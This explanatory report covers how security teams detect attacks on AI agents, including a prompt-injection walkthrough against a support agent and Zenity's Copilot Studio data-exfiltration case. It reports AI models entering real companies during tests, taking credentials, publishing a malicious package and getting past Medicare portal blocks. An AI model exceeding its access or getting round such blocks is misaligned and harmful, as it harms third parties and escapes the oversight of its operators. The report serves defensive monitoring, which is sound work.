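# How signals from AI systems reach security operations

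## How security teams find attacks, and what AI systems change

Security operations is the daily work of watching an organisation's computers for attacks, investigating suspicious activity and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. Larger organisations usually give this work to a dedicated in-house or contracted team, called a security operations centre (SOC). SOCs originally watched servers, laptops, networks and user accounts, and many now have AI systems to watch as well. An AI system here means a model together with the software, data, tools and permissions around it. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as reading files or sending email.

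Organisations collect a lot of security information about AI systems, such as activity records and the results of test attacks. Whether any of it would lead someone to notice a real attack depends largely on procedures that security operations centres (SOCs) developed before they had AI agents to monitor.

### From event to response

Suppose someone steals an employee's password and logs in at night from a country where the company has no staff. The login server records the login. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, so the login is an event. It becomes an incident if it endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or if it breaks the law or a security policy. Few events are incidents,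 and the SOC's job is to find them.

The record goes to the SIEM (security information and event management), the central store where a security team collects, searches and correlates records. In *To SOC or not to SOC?*, a 2023 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David S explains that the SIEM takes in logs, correlates them, checks them against rules and produces alerts. A detection rule is a condition on those records, such as "a successful login from a country this user has never logged in from". When a record meets the condition, the SIEM raises an alert, a notice with a severity level for a person or program to review.

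Few teams write all their rules themselves. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) draws on four widely used open-source systems whose makers supply regularly updated rules. Among them, Falco mainly covers Linux machines and cloud services, Suricata inspects network traffic, and Sigma is a rule format focused on Windows threats. The SOC in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network intrusion rules, had about 290,000 rules. Its staff treated some 9,000 of them as informational, in some cases because they fired so often on harmless traffic. Only 791 of the rest fired during the period studied, and a minority of those caused much of the wasted work.

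The next step is triage, which means deciding which alerts are real, how serious they are and who handles them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual staffing model, in which first-tier analysts do the triage, a second tier investigates, and a third hunts for attacks that no rule caught and does the forensic work. NIST advises ranking incidents by factors such as the importance of the machine, the data at stake and how far the attacker has got, rather than taking them in order of arrival.

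A "false alarm" can mean several things at this point. The investigations collected for *CORTEX* (2025), a system for automating triage, have labels that distinguish between faulty rule logic, faulty data and "benign positives". A benign positive usually means an alert on activity that matched the rule but had an innocent explanation, such as an employee checking her email while on holiday abroad.

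If she was at home asleep, the investigation starts. An analyst works out the order of events, which files the intruder opened, and how the password leaked. Containment stops the incident from spreading, in this case by disabling the account and ending its open sessions. The SOC may delay containment because watching the intruder yields evidence, but NIST warns that the delay can be dangerous. Correction means removing whatever the intruder left behind, restoring normal service, and fixing the weakness, perhaps by requiring a second proof of identity at login.

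Every step depends on the one before it, and most of all on the first record. David S calls an incident without logs "a bad place to be" and warns that logging can stop without anyone noticing. His remedy is to write a known marker to the logs at intervals and raise an alert when it doesn't appear. He also points out that outside analysts may not know how a particular project fits together. This matters more with an agent, because an analyst who doesn't know which records the agent normally opens has little basis for recognizing unusual activity.

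### A support agent and a planted instruction

For example, a company might run an AI agent that answers customer support email. The agent reads each message in the support mailbox, looks up the customer's record in a database and sends a reply, using a separate tool for each step. It uses these tools through an account that can open any customer's record and send email to any address.

An attacker writes to the same support address. The email opens with a complaint about a late delivery and continues with instructions for the agent to collect other customers' records and send them to an address the attacker controls. If the model treats this text as part of its own instructions, the agent complies. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in what a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Specialists call this variety indirect because the attacker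 has no direct access to the AI system and only puts text where the system will pick it up.

A very similar attack has worked on a commercial platform. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how researchers at the security company Zenity built a simplified replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. One email got the replica to send out an internal file listing staff and the customer accounts they managed. Another got it to query the connected customer database and email out dozens of records, as many as fitted into one message. Neither attack required anyone to click on anything. Zenity told Microsoft about the flaw in February 2025, and Microsoft rated it critical and fixed it in April. The researchers ran the attacks on their own replica, so the results are evidence that the attacks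 worked on the platform but not that anyone had tried them on McKinsey.

The traces such an attack leaves are quite unlike those of the stolen password:

1. An email arrives from a stranger. Strangers write to the support address all day.
2. The agent opens it, as it opens every email.
3. The model treats part of the text as an instruction. This happens inside the model, and no login or change of permissions marks the moment.
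4. The agent queries the customer database with its own valid account.
5. The agent sends an email to an address outside the company, which is what a support agent is for.

A rule that looks for malware, failed logins or a new device finds nothing here. The activity differs from an ordinary day's in how many records the agent opened, whose records they were, and whether the recipient should have received them. Even the recipient may look right, because an attacker can ask the agent to send the data as a reply to the original email. A detection rule can use these details only if they are logged.

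### What AI systems change

Attackers have long planted commands in data. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, a website's search box, and a badly built site runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no equivalent fix exists for language models. A model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between the two. Researchers make attacks harder by training models to give priority to real instructions and by marking untrusted passages as data. David C thinks these methods add a distinction that the underlying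 technology lacks, so prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has. Whether or not he is right about the future, some attacks will get past prevention now, so a SOC needs to be able to detect them.

Spotting the planted text by its wording is a weak method. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can rephrase without limit. Sharbat criticizes Microsoft's fix for the same reason. Zenity's own tests suggest that the fix was mainly a filter for injected text. Zenity sells protection for agents, so it has an interest in finding such filters weak, though the NCSC does not. The planted text also doesn't have to look like a command. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) defines the problem more broadly, as attacker-controlled data that the model mistakes for another part of its context. In one test task from *Understanding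 and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), an agent treated a handoff note as the authority on when its job was finished, and so turned a local draft into an outgoing email.

An AI system can also behave differently from one run to the next when given the same input. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), gives this as one reason to keep measuring AI systems after release. A test attack that fails once may succeed on the next attempt, so a single failed attack is poor evidence of safety. An analyst who feeds yesterday's suspicious email to the agent again may see it behave well, so the only dependable account of what the agent did is the record from the time.

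The last change concerns permissions. When an attacker prompts the support agent to open a customer's record, the request reaches the database from the agent's account, which is authorized to open it. Security engineers have long called this kind of program a confused deputy, meaning one with wide permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using them on their behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit what the agent can do. He repeats a rule from an online discussion that a model handling someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the support agent could open only the sender's own record while handling her email, so the attack would yield very little.

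How much an injection matters depends on what the system can do. An injection against a tool that only summarises can bias the summary (Microsoft, 2026), whereas an injection against an agent can trigger an action.

David C expects that attackers will probably need several attempts, so failed tool calls may alert defenders to an attack early. Zenity's researchers worked in stages, first getting the replica to email them the names of its data sources and tools, and then taking customer data.

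### Four signals, four questions

Information about the security of an AI system reaches an organisation in four forms.

| Signal | Question it answers | Example for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry: the records a system emits about its own activity | What happened? | At 10:42 the agent opened 40 customer records and sent one email |
| Posture finding: a discovered weakness in how a system is configured, connected or permitted | What could happen? | The agent's account can open every record and write to any address |
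| Red-team finding: a record of a test attack that succeeded, with the conditions under which it did | What has been shown to work? | A tester's email made the agent send out a dummy record in 3 tries out of 10 |
| Runtime detection: a judgement, made while the system runs or soon after, that some activity may be an attack | What may be happening now? | An outgoing email contains data about people other than the sender |

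A posture finding holds whether or not anyone has used the weakness. For example, Sharbat advises naming the exact addresses that may trigger an agent, and a company's failure to do so would be a posture finding. His emails to the replica are red-team findings, and so is a case in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), where a forged message led an email assistant to forward a login verification code to an outsider. Telemetry is the closest of the four to plain fact, but it doesn't include a judgement about what the activity means. Forty records and one email may be an attack or ordinary work. A runtime detection includes that judgement, which may be wrong.

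Only telemetry and runtime detections fit the SOC's usual path without further work. Posture findings and red-team findings do not come from a live attack, so someone has to deliberately add them to the SIEM or the triage queue. Otherwise, the analyst who later sees the forty records will not know that the agent's permissions were too wide or that a tester had already made the same attack work.

### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and accidents

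News reports and company statistics often group three kinds of event together. The planted email is an attack on an AI system. A fraudster who uses a language model to write convincing invoices to the company's finance department is attacking with AI. In that case, the company may not own an AI system, and the traces appear in the usual places, such as mail filters and payment records. An attack can be both, for example when an attacker has a model draft the planted text.

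AI systems can also cause harm that nobody intended. For example, the support agent might confuse two customers with the same name and email one of them the other's record. In the telemetry, this can look almost identical to a small prompt injection, because both show a lookup and an outgoing email containing the wrong person's data. To tell them apart, an analyst needs the text that the agent read beforehand. The cause determines whether the team should search for the attacker's other emails or repair the lookup.

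The SOC may need to handle the accident even if no attacker was involved, because a breach of security policy is enough to count as an incident under NIST's definition. Darktrace, which sells automated response and so has a stake in the matter, argues that intent matters for the investigation but not for the need to stop the damage. That seems right for containment. In practice, it is less clear who is responsible. At one of the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues, a participant asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?"

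### Measuring a detection rule

Suppose the company writes a rule for the support agent and tests it on 10 emails that carry working injections and 1,000 harmless ones. The rule raises an alert on 8 of the 10 attacks and on 20 of the harmless emails.

Recall is the share of real attacks that raise an alert, here 8 of 10, or 80 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity that raises an alert, here 20 of 1,000, or 2 per cent. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, here 8 of 28, or about 29 per cent. Precision falls as attacks get rarer, even if the rule stays the same. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

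The meaning of a published rate depends on its denominator. Ndichu and colleagues, for example, calculate their false-positive rate as a share of harmless alerts rather than of all harmless activity, and they count a false positive only when an analyst mistook a harmless alert for an attack.

In live operation, a SOC can calculate precision from its triage decisions, to the extent that they are correct. Recall is much harder to calculate because it requires counting the attacks that raised no alert, and those never enter the queue. The company in the example could calculate its recall of 80 per cent only because its own testers had sent the ten emails.

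## Would an organisation know that its AI system had been attacked?

Missed attacks leave no alerts to count, so researchers who want to know how common they are tend to ask staff for their opinion. Several organisations published such surveys in 2026. The results sound bleak, but most of the questions were about attacks that criminals carry out with AI. A company could be poor at recognising those and still notice when someone hijacks its AI support agent, or the reverse.

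### What the surveys asked

ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and risk staff, polled 681 professionals in Europe between 6 and 22 February 2026, and 35 per cent could not say whether an AI-powered cyberattack had hit their organisation. ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* presents the figure as a share of organisations. Compare the Cloud's *One in three European organisations cannot confirm whether AI-powered attackers have hit* (2026) does the same in its headline, but its text gives the figure as a share of respondents and the period as the past 12 months. The sample includes auditors and privacy staff, who may never hear what the security operations centre finds, so a respondent may not know about an attack that the organisation has detected.

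The question is also hard to answer well. A fraudulent invoice drafted by a language model looks much like one drafted by a competent fraudster, and a SOC can catch the email and block the sender without knowing who or what wrote it. "Don't know" may be the right answer even in a well-run company, and some of the people who gave a firm yes or no may have had little basis for it. The figure has almost no bearing on the support agent, because an attacker can type the planted email by hand, in which case the attack isn't AI-powered.

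ISACA reports that 42 per cent of the same 681 people were confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators, and 11 per cent were completely confident. That question covered accidents as well as attacks, and it concerned what happens after somebody has noticed the incident. Asked how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident, 59 per cent did not know and 21 per cent said within half an hour. ISACA infers that in most organisations a compromised system could run unchecked for more than half an hour. The figures don't establish this, because the inference counts the 59 per cent who did not know, and only about 20 per cent of respondents gave any other answer.

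Onapsis (2026) surveyed 204 senior security leaders in June, all at US organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Onapsis sells security for SAP, a widely used brand of software that large companies use to manage their accounts, orders and stock. It found that 68.6 per cent were only "somewhat" or "not very" confident that their defences could detect an AI-based attack. That figure combines two different answers, and someone who is somewhat confident may have good reason to be. *The State of AI and ERP Security* (Onapsis, 2026) states the same result more strongly, as an admission by nearly 69 per cent of executives that their defences "cannot reliably detect" such attacks. The respondents rated their own confidence, and the survey did not test whether their defences worked.

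The Onapsis question also seems to be about attacks that use AI. The company's other headline result is that 22 per cent of respondents reported an incident in the past year in which attackers used AI to exploit their business software.

A survey by Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, which sells software for managing accounts and permissions, comes closer to addressing attacks on AI systems. Çıtak (2026) reports that 95 per cent of its 235 respondents, all senior security leaders at large enterprises, doubted that they could detect or contain misuse of AI agents. Misuse includes an employee giving an agent a forbidden task as well as an attacker planting instructions in an email. The wording also combines detection with containment, so the 95 per cent may include people who expect to detect misuse but doubt that they could contain it. In the same survey, 92 per cent lacked full visibility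 of their AI identities, the accounts that AI tools use to log in. This may be the more useful figure, since a SOC can hardly monitor an account it doesn't know about.

Only one of these studies directly counts attacks on AI systems. It is a yearly study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which IBM sponsors and analyses (IBM, 2026). The latest edition covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and more than 20 per cent of them reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The headline of IBM's announcement is about the one in four malicious breaches that were "AI-enabled", meaning that attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) distinguishes the two and uses the term "AI-related breach" only for an attack on AI models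 or applications.

A year earlier, IBM (2025) found that 13 per cent of organisations had had such a breach and another 8 per cent did not know whether they had. That 8 per cent is the closest any of these surveys comes to answering the question here. It is surprisingly low, but the study included only organisations that had already discovered at least one breach of some kind. This leaves out companies that never notice anything, which are the ones most likely to have missed an attack on their AI system. The rise from 13 to over 20 per cent is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect more attacks, more AI systems to attack, or better detection.

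The causes that breached organisations reported also suggest which attacks go unnoticed. The two most common, at 27 per cent each, were badly configured cloud services and compromised plug-ins, applications or programming interfaces. SOCs have watched for both for years. IBM puts the average loss from prompt injection incidents at 5.89 million dollars, so some organisations do identify them. Still, a study of known breaches will tend to undercount attacks whose only traces look like the agent's ordinary work.

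### Three intrusions found late

In each of three incidents in 2026, an AI system entered computers it had no permission to enter, and people did not work out what had happened until weeks or months later.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the affected organisations heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three) | 30 July |
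| A Gemini model enters three companies | May | Late July at the latest | Before Google's confirmation | 18 September |
| An OpenAI agent opens files behind a Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September |

None of these incidents was an attack on an AI system, since nobody planted instructions or took control of a model. The developers did not intend them, but they were still intrusions for the organisations affected. They are relevant here because most of the evidence was in stored records, as it would be after an attack on the support agent.

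Anthropic, the company responsible, describes the best documented of the three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic uses capture-the-flag exercises to test how well its Claude models can hack. In these exercises, the model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside security firm, supplied some of the practice networks. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

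In four runs of one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional one, found the real one online, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's infrastructure. In the last exercise, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

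The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected any of this. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package, but the removal did not lead Anthropic to the model that had uploaded it.

Anthropic had the evidence all along in its transcripts of test runs, which include the reasoning the model writes out as it works. In all four Opus runs, that reasoning shows the model recognizing at some point that the company was real. Mythos noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then persuaded itself otherwise. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had acted on these passages. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

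On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. It began two days later and had identified three incidents by the following day, involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. Reviewers would be unlikely to find so few runs by reading transcripts at random, but they found them quickly once they knew what to look for. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) mentions a fourth incident that Anthropic reported later.

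The Gemini case also began in one of Irregular's tests. In May, a Gemini model with unintended internet access guessed a password to get into a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It got into two other companies with credentials it found in public repositories. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed the episode on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Irregular had told Google and the other affected AI companies in late July. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, says in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* that Google made sure the three companies knew.

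According to ETV Bharat, Google did not announce it because the model had stopped by itself in each case, which Google took to mean that the safety checks had worked as intended. That is a reasonable point about harm but a weaker one about detection, because a person finds out that a model has stopped itself only if the stop raises an alert or someone reads the transcript. The companies whose systems the model entered also have to change their passwords, even though it stopped.

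In the Medicare case, a government agency missed the intrusion. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public medical spending as part of an internal test of its abilities. On 18 June, the agent got into the infrastructure behind a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The portal holds totals rather than individual medical histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records.

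*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that "blocks" had refused the agent and that it found a way around them. If so, the portal refused some requests before the agent got in. A SOC can write a rule to detect a run of refusals followed by a success, if the portal logs the refusals and someone collects the logs. Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

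OpenAI found the activity on 11 August, 54 days after the event. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays OpenAI's statement and reports in the Guardian, dates the discovery to mid-August, during a review of earlier training and test activity carried out after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took another 30 days to tell the Australian government. It has since said that it wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI emailed the notice to a public inbox for vulnerability reports, which Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, checked once a day. Staff read the email on 11 September and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, on 15 September.

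Anthropic and OpenAI both found their incidents because of what had happened at Hugging Face. Google's case was probably discovered because of the same event. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July and Irregular told the AI companies in late July, though the link between these notifications is inferred from the dates.

This makes the delays easy to misread. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the average time to identify a breach in the IBM study as 183 days. All three AI incidents came to light faster than that, but routine monitoring had little to do with it. If Claude had entered those companies in January, the records would most likely have sat there for six months, or for about a week if it had entered in mid-July. Without the news from Hugging Face, it is impossible to say how long they would have sat there. The 183-day average has a related flaw, because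 it can include only breaches that somebody eventually identified.

These cases are limited evidence about the support agent. Anthropic ran its tests without the monitoring it applies to released models, so they aren't a fair test of a company's live system. But the organisations the models entered were running live systems, and the ones Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. The models also weren't trying to avoid detection. An attacker who wants customer records probably won't scan 9,000 targets on the way, and so will leave less to notice.

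If the support agent had sent out forty customers' records in April, the planted email would still be in the mailbox and the lookups might still be in the database log. The company might not look for them until a customer complained or another firm announced a similar attack. By then, the agent's own records might have been deleted. The Medicare intrusion was 54 days old when OpenAI found it, and the earliest Claude incident was older than that. A company that deletes its agent's records after 30 days could have run the same searches and found nothing.

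### How much a quiet year proves

If the company with the support agent has had no alert about it for a year, its managers may take this as a sign that nobody has attacked the agent. The strength of that evidence depends on recall, the share of attacks that trigger an alert.

As an illustration, suppose the company would have put the chance of a successful attack during the year at 20 per cent before looking at its alerts. IBM's similar figure can't be used here because it is a share of organisations that had already found a breach. Among 1,000 companies in the same position, attackers would have succeeded against 200. If recall is 30 per cent, 60 of those 200 would get an alert and 140 would not. Leaving aside false alarms for now, the other 800 would get no alert either. Of the 940 companies without an alert, 140, or about 15 per cent, would have been successfully attacked. A year without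 alerts therefore lowers the estimate from 20 per cent to about 15.

| Recall | Attacked companies with no alert | All companies with no alert | Chance of an attack, given no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 30% | 140 | 940 | 14.9% |
| 60% | 80 | 880 | 9.1% |
| 80% | 40 | 840 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. With *p* for the chance of an attack before looking and *r* for recall, the chance of an attack given no alert is

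*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)].

A year without alerts multiplies the odds that an attack occurred by 1 − *r*, where *r* is recall. At 90 per cent recall, the odds fall from 1:4 to 1:40. At zero recall, they don't change. A company whose logging has failed unnoticed has zero recall, as in the top row of the table, and it sees no more alerts than a company that wasn't attacked.

The starting estimate also matters. A company that holds valuable data and puts the chance that it has been attacked at 50 per cent would only lower that estimate to 41 per cent after a year without alerts, assuming 30 per cent recall. A company that starts at 5 per cent would end at about 3.6 per cent.

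Leaving out false alarms doesn't change the answer if they occur equally often at attacked and unattacked companies and independently of the real alerts, because they then remove the same fraction of quiet companies from both groups. But a real SOC almost always has a queue of alerts that analysts looked at and dismissed. "We found nothing" then means that analysts confirmed no alerts, so the recall in the formula has to cover the analysts as well as the rule. If a rule fires on 80 per cent of attacks and analysts recognize three quarters of the genuine alerts, recall for the whole process is 60 per cent, and the chance that a company was attacked in a year in which it found nothing is 9 per cent instead of 5.

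Repeated attempts could make an attacker easier to detect. If an attacker tries five times and each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of raising an alert, the chance that all five go unnoticed is 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent, so recall for the whole campaign is about 83 per cent. But misses are rarely independent. If a rule misses the first email because the system never logs which records the agent opened, it will miss the next four for the same reason, and recall for the campaign will stay at or near the level for a single attempt.

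Most companies don't know their recall. A company that thinks 30 and 90 per cent are equally likely should use the average, 60 per cent, which again gives 9 per cent. To get a better estimate, it has to measure its recall.

### What unannounced drills establish

The company's ten test emails measured the recall of a single rule. The calculation above requires the recall of the whole process, from the first log entry to the analyst's decision, which an unannounced drill tests. A tester sends the support address an email with a working injection aimed at dummy customer records, then notes whether anyone identifies the attack within a set time, such as one working day. The analysts on duty aren't told in advance, because people who expect a test look harder.

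Suppose the SOC catches 20 out of 20. Its recall may still be below 100 per cent, since a SOC that misses one attack in ten could easily do the same by luck. The usual approach is to work out how low recall could be before a perfect score became implausible. If recall is *r* and the drills are independent, the chance of catching all 20 is *r*²⁰, which equals 5 per cent when *r* is about 0.86. If recall were any lower, a perfect score would turn up less than one time in 20. Statisticians call 86 per cent the 95 per cent lower confidence bound. The probability that recall is above 86 per cent isn't necessarily 95 per cent, because it also depends on what the company believed before the drills.

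| Drills caught | Measured recall | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 55% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 74% |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 78% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 100% | 95% |

A small number of drills establishes very little. The rule that caught 8 of 10 test emails has a measured recall of 80 per cent, but its true recall could be about half. A quiet year lowers the 20 per cent chance of an attack to about 11 per cent if recall is 49 per cent, and to about 3.4 per cent if recall is 86 per cent. Raising the lower bound on recall from 86 to 95 per cent takes 39 more drills without a miss, and reaching 99 per cent takes 299 in all.

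If the organisation detects every drill, the highest plausible miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of drills. For 20 drills, this gives 15 per cent, close to the exact figure of 14 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to failures. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusions, but if we treat them as two drills, a SOC with recall as high as 78 per cent would still miss both about one time in 20. They are also not a fair sample, because if one of them had noticed and traced the activity in May, Anthropic would have heard about it then and might have found the other incidents much earlier.

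The bound of 86 per cent also holds only for attacks like the ones in the drills. If the tester sends the same email 20 times, the company learns how reliably it catches that email, but not whether it would catch an attacker who words the request differently, hides it in an attachment, or has the agent leak one record a day instead of forty at once. Using several kinds of attack helps, but leaves fewer drills of each kind. With 20 drills divided equally among four kinds, a perfect score gives a lower bound of only 55 per cent for each kind taken separately. The overall figure of 86 per cent would then apply to attackers who use the four kinds in equal proportions, and there is no reason to expect them to.

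Testers also have to decide which drills count towards recall. If the model ignores the planted text, the attack has failed, so an analyst who raises no alarm has not missed a successful attack. Counting these drills as misses would make recall look too low, while counting them as catches would make it look too high by crediting the SOC with something the model did. It is simplest to leave them out and keep sending emails until 20 have worked. Catching failed attempts is also useful, but should be counted separately.

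A company will want to use a missed drill to write a better rule. The same email can then no longer measure recall, because the new rule will catch it, so the tester needs new ones. Old results also go out of date for other reasons. A different model may respond to other wordings, a software update may drop a field from the logs, and the analyst who caught most of the drills may leave. Twenty successes from last spring are weak evidence about a support agent that has since had its model replaced and gained a tool for issuing refunds.

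## What the OpenTelemetry conventions record about an AI agent

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software a common format for telemetry, which now includes standard names for what AI systems do. Developers mostly use it to find out why a program is slow or failing. *Inside the LLM Call*, an OpenTelemetry introduction for developers, opens with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question. The same telemetry can help an investigator work out why a support agent opened forty customer records, if the company has kept the right parts of it.

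### Spans and their fields

A trace is the record of one task from start to end, and a span is one step in it. Each span has a name, a start and end time, its own identifier, and the identifiers of its trace and of any larger step it belongs to. Software can use these identifiers to rebuild the task as a tree. Further details go into named fields, and OpenTelemetry's "semantic conventions" are the agreed names and meanings of those fields. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, points out that two teams can both send valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a model call means. The conventions for generative AI are meant to prevent such disagreements.

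Three kinds of span matter most for the support agent. The names below come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, as they stood in spring 2026.

| Span | Step | Main fields | Fields that need opting in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | One run of the agent | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version`, `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` |
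| `chat` | One call to a model | `gen_ai.provider.name`, `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model`, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | The same three |
| `execute_tool` | One use of a tool | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |

The usage fields count tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The conventions always require only a few of the main fields, require others when the information is available, and recommend the rest, including the token counts. Two agents can therefore both follow the conventions and leave quite different records.

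Another span type, `retrieval`, records a search of a document collection. Its optional `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` field lists the documents found, each with an identifier and a relevance score. If an attacker had planted the instructions in a help article instead of an email, an investigator could use the identifier to find them, provided nobody had edited the article since.

This information is recorded only if some code creates the spans. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* notes that some agent frameworks include this code, while others rely on separate software. Developers may also have to add spans by hand for tools they wrote themselves. If a trace shows no database lookup, the agent may not have made one, or nobody may have written the code to record it.

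### The attacked task, span by span

Suppose the planted email reaches the support agent at 10:42. The agent runs on a model called `model-a` and has three tools, `read_email`, `lookup_customer` and `send_email`. The model calls `read_email` to read the new message, requests forty customer lookups, and then uses `send_email` to send the results to the attacker. If every step is instrumented, the task produces 47 spans.

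| No. | Span | Visible without content capture | Visible with content capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `invoke_agent support-agent` | Which agent ran, which version, and when | The agent's standing instructions, in `gen_ai.system_instructions` |
| 2 | `chat model-a` | Model and token counts | The request to read the email, in `gen_ai.output.messages` |
| 3 | `execute_tool read_email` | The agent read an email | The planted text, in `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |
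| 4 | `chat model-a` | Model and token counts | The planted text as the model received it, in `gen_ai.input.messages` |
| 5–44 | `execute_tool lookup_customer` | Forty lookups | Each customer number, in `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, and each record, in `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |
| 45 | `chat model-a` | A jump in `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | The request to send the forty records, in `gen_ai.output.messages` |
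| 46 | `execute_tool send_email` | The agent sent an email | The recipient and the text, in `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` |
| 47 | `chat model-a` | The task ended normally | The model's closing message |

Even without the last column, the company could write a rule that alerts when one task contains more than five lookups. Token counts would help if the lookup tool could return many customers at once, because the trace would then contain only one lookup span. Forty records of about 300 tokens each would add about 12,000 tokens to the input of the next model call.

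Neither method works against an attacker who asks for a single record. The agent reads one email, looks up one customer and sends one reply, as it does for an honest complaint. The difference is that the customer number doesn't belong to the sender, but that number is in an opt-in field.

The planted text appears both in the result of `read_email` and in the input to the next model call, because the conventions treat tool results as part of the chat history. The input is better evidence of what the model received, since the application may have shortened or reformatted the email first. The recording code may also shorten messages. If it keeps only the first few thousand characters, an attacker's instructions at the end of a long email could be missing from the trace even though the model received them.

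### What an investigation loses without the text

Without content capture, an analyst still has the mailbox, the mail server and perhaps the database log, but not the connection between them. The trace contains no evidence of which incoming email led to the lookups, and the agent may have been handling several emails at once on a busy morning.

Without the text, the analyst also can't easily tell an attack from an accident, or search the mailbox for other emails with the same wording.

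Anthropic's review of its old transcripts suggests that stored text can help investigators. The transcripts showed that a model had recognised its target as a real company, which a list of tool names and token counts would be unlikely to reveal. But the review had no comparison group, and published experiments that compare investigations with and without stored text are hard to find.

A company could test this in its unannounced drills by giving analysts the full trace in some and only the fields that don't require opting in in others. It would then compare how often the analysts identified the planted email, how long they took, and whether they listed the affected customers correctly. Ten drills in each group could reliably detect only a large difference.

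### Why the text is off by default

OpenTelemetry advises that recording code should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the developer opts in. It cites storage costs, regulation, and the need for different access rules for operational and user data. In its Python tools, developers opt in through the `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT` setting. Dashboards can work without this text, so a developer who never sets it may learn only during an investigation that the traces don't contain it.

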